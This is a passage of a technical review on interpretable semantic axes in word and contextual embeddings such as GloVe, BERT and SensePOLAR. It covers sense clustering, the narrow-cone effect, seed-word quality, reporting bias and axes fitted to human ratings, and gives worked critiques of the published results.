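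These contextual vectors tend to group by sense. For *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019), Coenen, Reif and colleagues took 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a given word and plotted BERT's vectors for it. The vectors for "die" formed separate clusters for three meanings. Within one cluster, the sentences were roughly ordered by how many people died. *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (2019) plotted six senses of "bank" in three models and found clearly separate clusters only in BERT, and only for some of the senses. According to *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (2020), BERT puts most occurrences in distinct clusters but does not separate a few senses well, such as two geometric senses of "square".

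Such plots reduce each vector from hundreds of numbers to two, which can make clusters look tidier than they are, so Coenen and colleagues also ran a numerical test. They took sentences in which people had labelled the sense of each word, and averaged BERT's vectors for each sense. They then assigned each new occurrence of a word to the sense with the nearest average. This method had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 71.1, compared with 64.8 for always choosing a word's most frequent sense.

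The improvement is modest, but it matters for semantic axes because SensePOLAR uses the same kind of average for its poles. Some of the errors probably come from the sense labels, which are based on WordNet, a dictionary that separates verb senses people also find hard to tell apart. But BERT's vectors are also imperfect. *BERT Has Uncommon Sense* (2021) describes a study in which extra training on broad sense categories improved a BERT model on several tasks involving meaning.

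Vectors also vary within a cluster. Ethayarajh (2019) argued in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* that BERT does not simply pick one of a fixed list of sense vectors for each word. The vectors for words such as "the", "of" and "to" vary more between sentences than those of most other words, even though these words have few distinct senses. This is compatible with the clusters, which can contain smaller groups. For example, the vectors for "spring" as a season include a distinct group for the spring of a particular year.

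### Vectors in a narrow cone

Contextual vectors can also mislead anyone who reads scores from them, because even unrelated words look similar. Ethayarajh measured the cosine between randomly chosen words from different sentences, which would average 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, it averaged about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. BERT and ELMo also had averages above 0 in every layer that uses context. The vectors in all three models occupy a narrow cone.

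For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, although their second numbers are opposite. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

A semantic axis largely avoids the problem, because subtracting one pole from the other removes whatever both share, but the rated word still contains the shared part. If *m* is the shared vector and *d* the axis, every word's dot product with the axis includes the same amount, *m* · *d*. This moves the scale's zero point without changing how words rank on it. With cosines instead of dot products, the ranking can change too.

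The shared part is a bigger problem when someone compares scales to find the one that best describes a word. Suppose it adds 5 to every word's score on the first of two scales and nothing on the second. A word whose own scores are 1 and −3 will appear to score 6 and −3, so the first scale will seem to describe it best, as it will for most other words. Subtracting each scale's average score over many words recovers the 1 and −3.

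Subtracting the average vector from every word works best when the vectors have only one direction in common. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) found that this is mostly true of GPT-2, but that BERT's vectors share several directions and word frequency strongly influences the two main ones. Subtracting the average cannot remove a difference between common and rare words, so an axis from a common word to a rare one may partly measure frequency.

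Ethayarajh also reported a result that would weaken the case for averaging vectors into senses. After a correction for the narrow cone, a single fixed vector could explain less than 5 per cent of the variation in a word's vectors, on average, in every layer of all three models. This figure is hard to reconcile with the cosines. If a word's vectors have similar lengths and an average cosine of 0.6 with one another, one direction must account for at least 60 per cent of their total squared length. Even unrelated words reach that cosine in most of GPT-2's layers, but Ethayarajh's figure before the correction is only about 30 per cent. Most likely, the calculation removed each word's average before measuring the variation. If so, the result shows that a word's vectors spread out from their average in many directions, not that the average is a poor summary.

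### SensePOLAR step by step

SensePOLAR keeps POLAR's long list of scales but replaces the words at their ends with polar senses, each of which is one dictionary sense of a word. It has five steps:

1. Take pairs of opposite senses from WordNet, which lists "right" as a direction separately from "right" meaning correct. Of more than 6,000 pairs, Engler and colleagues kept the 1,763 that had an example sentence for both senses.
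2. Run each example sentence through BERT and take the vector of the pole word. For the direction sense of "right", one sentence is "A strange sound came from the right side."
3. Average the vectors from all the examples of a sense. If a word consists of several tokens, average those too.
4. Subtract the vector of one sense from that of its opposite to get an axis.
5. Take the vector of the word of interest in its own sentence and rewrite it with the same change of basis as POLAR. Then subtract the average profile of all the words in a large text, to correct for the narrow cone.

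The change of basis is linear, so subtracting the average profile at the end has the same effect as subtracting the average vector at the start.

WordNet has one pair of "black" and "white" senses for colour and another for ethnicity, so SensePOLAR has two black–white scales. Engler and colleagues placed celebrities and nationalities on the ethnicity scale, and the positions mostly matched the people's ethnicities. Words such as "milk" and "coal" were close to neutral on that scale, but "coal" and "snow" were clearly separated on the colour scale. A single scale built from the words "black" and "white", without distinguishing their senses, would have mixed colour with ethnicity.

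The separation between senses may be due partly to the change of basis rather than to the sense vectors alone. When scales overlap, each one affects the others' coordinates, so "coal" may be neutral on ethnicity partly because the colour scale has already accounted for the overlap. Plain projections onto the two axes would show how far apart the senses are without this effect.

Engler and colleagues also tried "right" in three contexts and ranked all the scales by the absolute size of the word's coordinates.

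| Context | Rank of left–right (direction) | Rank of wrong–right (correctness) | Rank of wrong–right (lawfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| he went to the right | 1 | 44 | 55 |
| his argument is right | 38 | 1 | 27 |
| film rights | 32 | 291 | 9 |

In every row, the appropriate scale ranks highest of the three. The separation is incomplete, because 38th out of 1,763 is still near the top, so "right" in "a right argument" keeps some association with direction. The test is also fairly easy, because "right" is both the rated word and a pole of all three scales. The method only has to place one use of "right" near other uses in the same sense, much as in Coenen and colleagues' test. A harder test would be to show that "port" falls towards "left" when it means a side of a ship and stays neutral when it means a wine.

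Because every occurrence has its own vector, SensePOLAR can compare the same position in two sentences. Engler and colleagues gave BERT a sentence that began "Because he is black, he works as a" and left the occupation blank, then replaced "black" with "white". The vectors for the blank differed most on the scale from employed to unemployed, with "black" moving the prediction towards unemployment. This is a useful way to look for a bias that nobody has thought to test for, but a single sentence cannot show how general the bias is.

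The weakest part of the method is its example sentences. Engler and colleagues found misspellings in WordNet's examples, and sentences that used a synonym instead of the pole word. Some opposite senses even had the same example, such as "we docked at noon" for both docking and undocking. The vectors for "docked" would then be identical, and the axis between them would be zero. Even good examples can distort the axis if they are about different subjects, because the pole words' vectors will then differ for reasons unrelated to the contrast. Averaging over many examples would reduce this effect, but Engler and colleagues say that one suitable sentence is usually enough.

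### What the tests of SensePOLAR measured

Engler and colleagues first checked, on two benchmarks, whether a program could use SensePOLAR profiles in place of BERT's vectors. In SQuAD, the program must find the answer to a question in a passage. Switching to the profiles changed the share of exactly correct answers from 86.92 to 86.85 per cent on SQuAD's first version and from 80.88 to 81.06 per cent on its second. The other benchmark, GLUE, is a set of nine tasks.

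| GLUE task | Training examples | BERT | SensePOLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 393,000 | 84.49 | 84.04 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 364,000 | 90.59 | 90.15 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 105,000 | 91.54 | 91.58 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 67,000 | 91.51 | 91.40 |
| Is a sentence acceptable English? (CoLA) | 8,500 | 56.62 | 55.05 |
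| How similar are two sentences? (STS-B) | 7,000 | 89.03 | 84.17 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 3,700 | 84.31 | 82.84 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 2,500 | 63.18 | 59.93 |
| What does a pronoun refer to? (WNLI) | 634 | 56.34 | 56.34 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for CoLA and STS-B, which use correlations multiplied by 100. SensePOLAR lost less than half a point on the four large tasks but 1.5 to 5 points on four of the five small ones. A likely reason is that the researchers had to retrain the last part of the program on the new profiles, which have 1,763 numbers instead of 768. A few thousand examples may be too few to learn good weights for all 1,763.

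These benchmarks provide little evidence about word senses. As with POLAR, good accuracy does not show that the scales mean what their labels suggest. The program also used the vector of a special marker that BERT adds to every text. This vector summarises the whole text, so there is no particular word whose sense the scales could identify.

The survey in which people picked the best scales for 15 words addresses the question more directly, but with so few words, its figure of 87.6 per cent for the top scale is very uncertain. If that figure represents about 13 of the 15 words, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval is 60 to 98 per cent.

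The paper also reports agreement on the top two scales inconsistently, as about 65 per cent in the text and 55.8 per cent in the table. The table is the better source because it reports the probability that people chose both scales. The 65 per cent figure may be the probability that they chose the second scale given that they had chosen the first.

In a further experiment, people saw a word's ten highest-ranked scales and its scores on them, then chose which of the word's two common meanings the original sentence used. They chose correctly in around 95 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. This is the most direct evidence that people can use the profiles to tell senses apart. But Engler and colleagues picked the words by hand and do not say how many they used.

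People agreed with each other on about 78 per cent of the answers, which is consistent with 95 per cent accuracy if the accuracy figure comes from majority votes. Three people who are each right 87 per cent of the time, independently of one another, would agree on about 78 per cent of pairs of answers, and their majority would be right about 96 per cent of the time.

None of these experiments compared SensePOLAR with another method. Engler and colleagues argue that it is hard to judge which of two methods' differing interpretations is better, and that people's biases make it harder. That is a fair point about methods that work in very different ways, but the team could have built a second set of scales from the same BERT model, using each pole word's average vector across all its senses. If people had identified meanings equally well from those scales, the polar senses would have been unnecessary.

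### Sentences that fit only one end

In *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022) took more care over the sentences and did compare their axes with others. They also started from WordNet, but put an average of nearly ten similar adjectives at each pole. They collected up to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences for each adjective.

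Many of those sentences are of little use, because they would suit an opposite adjective just as well. Lucy and colleagues hid the adjective in each sentence and had BERT predict it. They threw out sentences in which words from the opposite pole were more probable on average than words from the adjective's own pole. Of the rest, they kept the 100 in which words from its own pole were most probable. This should also help separate word senses, since a sentence in which "correct" could replace "right" is unlikely to be about directions. The method only works for adjectives that BERT stores as a single token. If a pole had no such adjectives, they used random sentences instead.

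They also standardised the vectors by subtracting the average from each number and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a few numbers with a large range could not dominate the cosine.

Lucy and colleagues used a leave-one-out test to check an axis without human ratings. They removed one adjective, built the axis from the others, and checked whether the removed adjective fell on its own side. The adjective has to be removed because including it would shift the axis towards it. A pole's consistency is the average cosine between its left-out adjectives and the axis, with the sign set so that a positive value means the correct side. They called an axis consistent if neither pole had a negative average.

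| Vectors | Average consistency | Consistent axes |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.101 | 503 |
| BERT, random sentences | 0.084 | 393 |
| BERT, random sentences, standardised | 0.111 | 468 |
| BERT, selected sentences | 0.101 | 436 |
| BERT, selected sentences, standardised | 0.133 | 512 |

With random sentences and no standardising, BERT was worse than GloVe. Selecting the sentences and standardising were both necessary for BERT to clearly beat GloVe on average consistency, and even then it had only nine more consistent axes. Close to three in ten of the 723 original axes failed an undemanding test. GloVe's worst axes included left–right and east–west. BERT also did poorly on directions, and on lower-class–upper-class.

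Passing the test shows that the adjectives at each pole share some property that separates them from those at the other pole, but not that this property is the one the axis is labeled with. If all the words at one end were formal and all those at the other slang, the axis could be perfectly consistent and measure only style.

To check the methods against human judgement, Lucy and colleagues found the poles closest to 300 occupations in eleven fields, such as sports and government. Three students ranked the five methods by how well their top poles suited each field. The standardised axes from selected sentences had an average rank of 1.97, compared with 3.49 for GloVe and 3.58 for BERT with random sentences and no standardising. The leave-one-out test gave a similar order, which is some reason to trust it even though it uses no human raters.

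An occupation can be close to a pole that relates to its field but doesn't describe the people in it. Health occupations were close to "unhealthy", presumably because doctors work with sick people, and Engler and colleagues found "doctor" close to "guilty" for what may be a similar reason. Lucy and colleagues called such distances "a foggy window" into what words mean.

They then replaced every occupation with the word "person", so only the rest of the sentence could indicate the occupation. The top poles became much the same in every field, because BERT's vector for "person" depended more on the word itself than on its surroundings. The fields differed only when the researchers looked at how far each field's sentences moved "person" from its usual position. Students still ranked the same method first, with an average rank of 2.15 out of four, but its lead over the next method was within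 the margin of error.

This replacement makes it possible to track changes over time without training separate embeddings for every period, as static embeddings require. Lucy and colleagues studied posts from 2005 to 2019 in online forums for men with extreme views about women. They replaced words for women with "person" or "people" and scored up to 1,000 sentences a month. The sentences were closer to "detestable", "sickening" and "dirty" than those from ordinary relationship forums, especially from late 2017 to mid-2019. The score does not distinguish a writer who dislikes women from one who describes unpleasant things happening to them, so it is useful that anyone can inspect the sentences behind it.

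### Ranking adjectives by intensity

An axis can run between opposites, or between words on the same side of a scale that differ in intensity, such as "pretty" and "gorgeous" or "damp" and "wet". Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2020), in *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous*, asked whether a single direction in BERT represents intensity for all such scales.

They chose sentences in the opposite way to Lucy and colleagues. They looked for ten sentences that all the adjectives on a scale fitted about equally well, and put each adjective into all ten, so that differences between the vectors could not come from the surrounding words. For each scale, they subtracted the vector of the mildest adjective from that of the most extreme one. They averaged these differences over the scales in one dataset and used the result to rank the adjectives in another. To keep the test fair, they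 left out any scale whose mildest or most extreme word also appeared in the test data.

The table shows the percentage of adjective pairs that each method ranked correctly. For BERT and word2vec, it shows the best result obtained using an intensity direction from another dataset.

| Method | DeMelo (548 pairs) | Crowd (330 pairs) | Wilkinson (61 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, intensity direction | 64.6 | 73.9 | 93.4 |
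| word2vec, intensity direction | 63.3 | 65.7 | 80.3 |
| Rarer word is more intense | 57.5 | 60.6 | 75.4 |
| Word with fewer senses is more intense | 49.3 | 65.8 | 72.1 |
| Earlier method using dictionaries and phrases | 65.3 | 63.9 | 75.4 |

BERT did much better than word2vec on two of the datasets and about equally well on DeMelo. In DeMelo, 44 per cent of the scales contain adjectives that the annotators considered equally intense. A method based on cosines almost never predicts a tie, so it almost always gets those pairs wrong.

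BERT's lead over word2vec is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The researchers report the best of BERT's 12 layers for each result, whereas word2vec has no layers to choose from. On Wilkinson, the difference between 93.4 and 80.3 per cent is eight pairs of adjectives.

The intensity direction very probably contains some information about word frequency, because BERT's main directions do. The mildest adjective was also more common than the most extreme one on three quarters of the scales, so subtracting a mild word from an extreme one usually means subtracting a common word from a rarer one. The direction must contain more than frequency, because ranking by frequency alone did worse on all three datasets. But Garí Soler and Apidianaki did not measure how accurate the ranking would be with the frequency component removed.

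The direction can be estimated from very little data. The difference between "awesome" and "good" alone ranked up to 70.9 per cent of the pairs in Crowd correctly, and the difference between "horrible" and "bad" up to 65.5 per cent. This supports the idea that intensity has much the same direction on different scales, since "awesome" and "good" have nothing specifically to do with dampness or size.

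Selecting sentences carefully helped surprisingly little. With ten random sentences, the best result on Crowd was the same as with selected ones, and on DeMelo it fell only from 64.6 to 62.6 per cent. Garí Soler and Apidianaki suggest that BERT's vector for an adjective keeps much of what the model learned about the word in training, in any sentence. Most random sentences will also use a word in its most common sense, which is often the one the scale requires. This tendency would not help SensePOLAR, which needs rare senses as well. Using one sentence instead of ten reduced accuracy, especially when the sentence was random. This is a reason to be cautious about axes based on a single WordNet example.

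They also used the direction to interpret indirect answers. If someone asks whether an advertisement was good and hears that it was great, the reply means yes, because "great" is at least as intense as "good". The best version interpreted 74 per cent of 123 such answers correctly, about six more than the 69 per cent it would have got right by always answering yes.

### Senses in later models

Contextual vectors don't automatically make better axes. When Erk and Apidianaki built axes from the seed words of Grand and colleagues, GloVe and BERT both put 64 per cent of pairs in the same order as the human ratings. RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, did so for 57 per cent. But this comparison didn't measure how well BERT separates senses, because Erk and Apidianaki averaged each word's vectors over many sentences, which removes much of the effect of context, and the raters had seen the words without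 any context. A fairer test would need ratings of words in sentences, such as how dangerous a bat is in a cave and in a game of cricket.

BERT now belongs to an earlier generation of models. The version SensePOLAR used has 768 numbers per vector, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta has 8,192. Engler and colleagues designed SensePOLAR to work with any contextual model, but some recent research on axes in large language models does not separate word senses. Kozlowski and colleagues (2025) used the models' embedding matrices, which store one vector per token before the model has read a sentence, so all of a token's senses share the same vector, as in word2vec.

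*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* used the middle layers of Llama and Qwen models, where a word's vector depends on its context. But the only context was a short prompt asking the model to define the word or say what it associates with it. These prompts don't show whether "light" means bright or not heavy, so the vector may reflect the most common sense or a mixture. The antonyms that define the axes have the same problem, though averaging ten pairs per axis should reduce the influence of any one ambiguous word. Putting the rated words and the antonyms in sentences that make their senses clear would require few other changes to the method.

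## Why some axes fail, and repairs with human ratings

On a size axis that Erk and Apidianaki built in GloVe, an ant came out bigger than a dog. The seed words may define a direction other than size, "ant" may have an odd vector, or writers may rarely mention how big ants are. Better seed words can fix the first problem but not the last. Erk and Apidianaki corrected the order by adjusting the axis to fit human ratings of other animals, but this makes it unclear how much of the result still comes from the embedding.

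### Seed words that define the wrong direction

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 sets of seed words from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias in text. Seven of the papers reused seeds from earlier work on bias, and in five the researchers picked words by hand. Some sets already contained the association they were supposed to detect. A set for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so if a researcher used it to test whether a text links housework with women, the seeds themselves would partly create the link. A set for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled".

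To measure how much the choice of words matters, Antoniak and Mimno trained word2vec on several small collections of text, including readers' reviews of romance novels and of history books and biographies. They imagined a scholar who wants to know which reviewers write about women more negatively, and compared six published sets of words for women with an average vector for unpleasant things. One set consisted of words such as "she" and "her", another included "nun" and "heroine", and another "nanny" and "socialite". The two kinds of review hardly differed with some sets but differed greatly with others, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which set she used.

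They also proposed a check that needs no human ratings. They build an axis from two seed sets, rank every word in the vocabulary by its cosine with the axis, and take the difference between the two sets' average ranks. This difference, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is the axis's coherence. The scores below are for published seed sets in an embedding of Wikipedia articles.

| One end | Other end | Coherence |
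|---|---|---|
| executive, management, professional | home, parents, children | 0.93 |
| sister, mother, aunt | brother, father, uncle | 0.91 |
| countrywoman, sororal, witches | countryman, fraternal, wizards | 0.38 |
| surnames of Black Americans | surnames of white Americans | 0.05 |

The surnames failed for a simple reason: "Harris" and "Robinson" are on both lists.

A low coherence score is a useful warning, but a high score is only weak evidence that an axis is meaningful. Antoniak and Mimno also generated seed sets by picking a random word and adding its four nearest neighbours. An axis from "mile", "yards" and "feet" to "example", "instance" and "purposes" had a coherence of nearly 1, though it is hard to imagine what a word's position on it would mean. The score is also inflated because each seed pulls the axis towards itself. The leave-one-out test of Lucy and colleagues avoids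 this by checking only seeds that were not used to build the axis.

Seed sets that lie close together make poor axes. Across the generated sets, the more similar the two sets' average vectors were (measured by cosine), the less a single direction tended to explain of the variation in the differences between paired seeds (correlation −0.67). This is a problem for semantic axes in general, because opposites tend to have similar vectors, so the difference between them is short and accidents of the text make up more of it.

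Some methods depend on how the seed words are paired. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the partners in a list of gender pairs, so that "man" might stand opposite "she", principal component analysis no longer found one dominant direction. For social class, however, shuffled pairs gave a direction that explained more of the variance than matched pairs such as "richest" and "poorest". Shuffling doesn't change an axis that is the average of the differences, as in SemAxis. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022) reproduced the study's results and extended the analysis of set similarity to all the datasets. It described systematic seed selection as still at an early stage.

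Several researchers have since proposed measures of seed quality. *Forging Better Axes*, a 2023 preprint by Boutyline and Johnston, proposes PairDir, which measures how nearly parallel the differences between paired seeds are. Cultural Cartography's programming tutorial *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms* uses PairDir to search through randomly constructed pairs. The best pair, "vomitous" with "dense", scored only 0.057. *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (2026) proposes another measure.

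A reliable axis can still measure the wrong property. In the experiments of Grand and colleagues, the wetness axis ran from "land" to "ocean". Adding the pairs "desert" and "lake", and "shore" and "sea", would probably make the differences more parallel, and the axis would then measure more reliably where an animal lives. Testing whether it measures wetness requires comparing it with judgements of wetness.

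### Rated words with a second meaning

Even a sound axis can misplace a word. The seed-based size axis greatly overestimated the mammoth's size, and Erk and Apidianaki suggest this happened because "mammoth" is also an adjective meaning enormous. GloVe has only one vector for both uses, so phrases like "mammoth debt" and "mammoth task" raise the animal's estimated size.

This affected the mammoth's score far more than its rank. The mammoth ranked just above the whale on the axis instead of just below it, as in the human ratings. Adjusting the axis gave the mammoth a sensible score but still left it above the whale.

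Neu, Dillon and Erk, in *Rating-based property axes*, ran into the same problem when they looked for the verbs that score highest on axes for being alive, for thinking and for moving. The lists included "rat", "soldier" and "marshal", which can be verbs but seldom are. They plan to use contextual vectors next, which would let them pick out the occurrences where a word is used as a verb.

### What writers leave out

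Word frequencies in text can differ greatly from frequencies in the world, as "male nurse" and "black sheep" illustrate, and researchers call this reporting bias. It may explain why Engler and colleagues found "doctor" near "guilty" on their SensePOLAR scales, since journalists report a doctor's conviction but not an ordinary working day.

This effect can be strong. Suppose that courts convict 100 of a country's 100,000 doctors, and that newspapers print 20 sentences calling each of them guilty. Of the other 99,900, one in a hundred appears in a single sentence with the word "innocent". The text then contains 2,000 sentences with "doctor" and "guilty", but only 999 with "doctor" and "innocent". If the two adjectives are equally common overall, "doctor" will fall on the guilty side of the axis, even though 99.9% of doctors were never convicted. Adding ten more years of newspapers would not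 help, because they would have the same bias.

Reporting bias can also affect the ends of an axis. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026) questions the usual assumption that the two poles of a race axis are symmetrical and equally informative. If writers mostly mention a person's race when the person is not white, then they will usually describe white people without using the word "white", and the vector for "white" will reflect other uses of the word, such as describing paint and snow, more than it reflects white people.

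The explanation that writers left something out is easy to overuse, because one can nearly always think of a reason why they might have. "Doctor" could also lie near "guilty" because doctors testify at trials. Writers also don't leave out all physical facts. *Context Matters*, which used objects instead of adjectives as the ends of its axes, reports an average correlation with human ratings of 0.57 for concrete features such as size and furriness and 0.52 for more subjective ones such as cuteness.

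Programs trained on people's answers provide better evidence, because bad seed words cannot explain their failures. *Feature2Vec* (Derby, Miller and Devereux, 2019) cites a study by Rubinstein and colleagues in which such programs were better at predicting from word vectors that an apple is a fruit than that it is red or round. It also cites Sommerauer and Fokkens, who concluded that classifiers cannot learn some properties from word vectors at all.

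### The wrong text and the wrong category

*Context Matters*, by Iordan and his co-authors, suggests that general embeddings mix too many subjects. People think of size when they compare a bear with a bull as animals, but not when they compare them in the context of the stock exchange. An embedding trained on text about all subjects has to represent both contexts with the same vectors.

They therefore trained word2vec separately on Wikipedia articles about nature (about 70 million words) and about transport (about 50 million words). They compared the results with an embedding of all of English Wikipedia, about 2 billion words. The test objects were ten animals and ten vehicles, each rated by people on 12 features. Adding the transport articles to the nature articles made the embedding worse at predicting which animals people find similar. The correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.53, even though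 the training text still included all the nature articles.

The researchers also changed the ends of the axes. For animal size, they put a bird, a rabbit and a rat at one end and a lion, a giraffe and an elephant at the other. For vehicles, the axis ran from things like skateboards and scooters to things like spaceships. None of these objects was among the ten they scored.

Of the 24 features, embeddings trained on one domain matched human ratings best on 13, tied on 9 and did worse on 2 (cuteness and danger in animals). Axes with objects at their ends matched the ratings better than axes with adjectives on 18 features, tied on 5 and did worse only on danger in animals. Averaging the reported correlations over each category's 12 features shows the effect of each change separately.

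| Text and ends of the axis | Animals | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| All of Wikipedia, adjectives | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Matching domain, adjectives | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| All of Wikipedia, objects | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Matching domain, objects | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Using objects from the category instead of adjectives helped in every comparison. Training on matching text clearly helped with animals but made little difference for vehicles, where it did slightly worse with adjectives. An embedding trained on nature articles averaged 0.69 on vehicles, about the same as one trained on all of Wikipedia. Using examples from the category therefore looks like sound advice, but the case for training on the right domain is weaker than the count of 13 to 2 suggests.

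With only ten animals, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.60 runs from −0.05 to 0.89, so the result for any one feature could easily change with another ten.

Object ends also have a price, since choosing them takes some knowledge of the answers. Six well-chosen animals amount to six crude ratings.

### Fitting an axis to ratings

Erk and Apidianaki went further and used all the ratings they had. They took the object ratings that Grand and colleagues had collected and looked for the direction that matches them best. If *w* is a word's vector, *y* its average rating and *f* the axis, they wanted the word's position to rise in step with its rating:

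*w* · *f* ≈ *c* *y* + *b*,

where *c* and *b* are two numbers that convert the rating scale into positions on the axis. The program adjusts *f*, *c* and *b* to make the loss, a measure of the total error, as small as possible. The loss is the sum, over all rated words, of

(*w* · *f* − *c* *y* − *b*)².

They called this version FIT and tried two ways of adding seed words to it. FIT+SW treats the seeds as extra rated words. For danger, "deadly" gets a rating somewhat above the most dangerous object's and "harmless" one somewhat below the safest object's. FIT+SD keeps the fitted axis close to the ordinary seed-based axis *d*, by minimising

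α × (loss on the ratings) + (1 − α) × (1 − cosine of *d* and *f*).

The number α sets the balance between the two. FIT+S uses the seeds in both ways.

A fitted axis must be tested on words that were not used to fit it, so Erk and Apidianaki divided the words of each category into five parts, fitted the axis on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. With 50 words, each test has only ten words, or 45 pairs. To get more comparisons, they extended pairwise order consistency to a measure called r⁺-acc, which also counts whether each test word falls on the correct side of each training word. For example, if "tiger" and "butterfly" are training words for danger and "cat" is a test word, then "cat" should come after "butterfly" and before "tiger".

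| r⁺-acc on object features | GloVe | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Ratings only (FIT) | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Ratings, seeds as words (FIT+SW) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Ratings, close to the seed axis (FIT+SD) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Ratings, seeds in both ways (FIT+S) | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Ranking words by how often they occur scored 0.58, and ratings alone did worse. Ratings and seeds together reached 0.80 with GloVe and beat seeds alone in all 50 combinations of category and feature that Erk and Apidianaki compared. The gain averaged 27.3 points in the fifth of combinations where seeds alone did worst, and 1.7 points in the fifth where they did best. For example, the score for the cost of American states rose from 0.46 to 0.83, while the score for the gender of first names stayed at 0.87.

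Seeds used as words added nothing to FIT but 15 points to FIT+SD. This is odd, and Erk and Apidianaki do not give a specific reason for it.

Erk and Apidianaki also measured how far the predicted ratings were from the real ones. The real ratings had a variance of 1, so guessing the average for every object would give a mean squared error of about 1. FIT+S had an error of 0.7 with GloVe, which is modestly better than guessing, but 2.0 with BERT and 1.9 with RoBERTa, which is worse. The seed-based axes had errors above 1,000. It is hard to believe that bad seeds alone caused this, because Erk and Apidianaki used regression to convert the positions into ratings, and a regression on a useless axis should predict something near the average. The conversion itself may have caused the large errors.

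### Why ratings alone can fit anything

Erk and Apidianaki fitted FIT to all the ratings of a feature, without holding out any words, and it matched the ratings perfectly every time. When they scrambled the ratings, so that "butterfly" might get the danger rating for "tiger", FIT matched those perfectly too.

A smaller case shows why. Suppose that vectors have three numbers, "elephant" is (1, 0, 2) with a size rating of 3, and "mouse" is (0, 1, 1) with a rating of −1. Leaving out *c* and *b*, the axis (3, −1, 0) fits both ratings exactly, and so does (1, −2, 1). So does every axis of the form

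(3 − 2*t*, −1 − *t*, *t*),

whatever the number *t*. If the ratings are swapped, the axis (−1, 3, 0) fits the nonsense just as well. Now take an unrated word, "goat", with the vector (0, 0, 1). Its score on the axis is *t*, which can be anything at all. The two ratings have settled nothing about goats.

Fifty rated words in 300 dimensions give 50 equations for 300 unknowns. As long as no word's vector is a linear combination of the others, infinitely many solutions fit any list of ratings exactly. The seed axis helps by favouring one of these solutions.

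### Do comparisons with training words favour fitted axes?

r⁺-acc considerably favors axes fitted to human ratings over seed-based axes, because most of its comparisons include a training word. With 40 training words and 10 test words, it uses 45 comparisons between two test words and 400 between a test word and a training word. If the fitted axis matches its training words exactly, one of the two words is already in its correct place in about nine in ten comparisons, whereas a seed-based axis can misplace both.

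A fitted axis could order its training words perfectly but contain no information about new words and put them all in the middle. It would then always place a new word above a training word from the lower half of the scale. This is right every time if the new word belongs in the upper half, and half the time if it belongs in the lower half. The same holds in reverse for training words from the upper half, so the axis would get 75 per cent of comparisons between new and training words right. It would get pairs of new words right half the time, which brings its r⁺-acc to about 0.72. FIT+S's 0.80 is less impressive against this baseline than against 0.50, and BERT's 0.71 is about level with it.

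FIT matched its training words perfectly but scored only 0.54, probably because it placed new words far off the scale. Its mean squared error with GloVe was 113, a typical error of more than ten standard deviations. A word placed far above or below every training word is on the correct side of about half of them. The seeds may have helped FIT+S partly by keeping new words within a reasonable range.

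The measure also exaggerates how much ratings help where seeds fail. If a seed-based axis scores 0.46, an axis that fits the rated words well but can't predict new ones would still score about 0.72, a gain of 26 points. The score for ordering states by cost rose from 0.46 to 0.83 with ratings. That is well above 0.72, so the ratings probably did help there, but by much less than 37 points.

Neu and colleagues report both measures on the same object ratings, using another version of GloVe. Their third method, called ranking, is explained below.

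| Method | Test words only | With training words |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.629 | 0.631 |
| Ratings and seeds, as in Erk and Apidianaki | 0.701 | 0.779 |
| Ratings only, ranking | 0.703 | 0.797 |

Including the training words in the test doesn't change the seed axis's score, but it doubles the fitted axis's advantage, from about 7 points to about 15. Seven points is the better estimate of what ratings add. That is still a real improvement, since a typical axis orders 70 out of 100 pairs of new objects correctly instead of 63.

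Erk and Apidianaki's examples for individual words are just as mixed. A count of the pairs in their ranked lists of test words shows that, for 13 animals ranked by size, the seed-based axis ordered 63 per cent of pairs correctly and the fitted axis 82 per cent. For 21 items of clothing ranked by wealth, the seed-based axis ordered 79 per cent correctly and the fitted axis 73 per cent. The fitted axis put the sweatshirt above the dress and loafers below the belt. But over the full five-part test, with training words included, the score for the same feature rises from 0.62 with the seed-based axis to 0.82 with the fitted one.

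### Formality and complexity

Erk and Apidianaki also tried two features of style, using ratings of 1,274 words for formality and 1,160 for complexity. The ratings helped little or not at all for these features.

| r⁺-acc | Complexity, seeds | Complexity, FIT+S | Formality, seeds | Formality, FIT+S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| BERT | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| RoBERTa | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

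Their plausible explanation is that the seeds were already good. The seeds came from pairs of words with nearly the same meaning, such as "test" and "verify" or "train" and "railway", that people had compared for style. Subtracting one word's vector from the other's removes the shared meaning and leaves the style, so these pairs are closer to a controlled comparison than "skinny" and "heavy" are.

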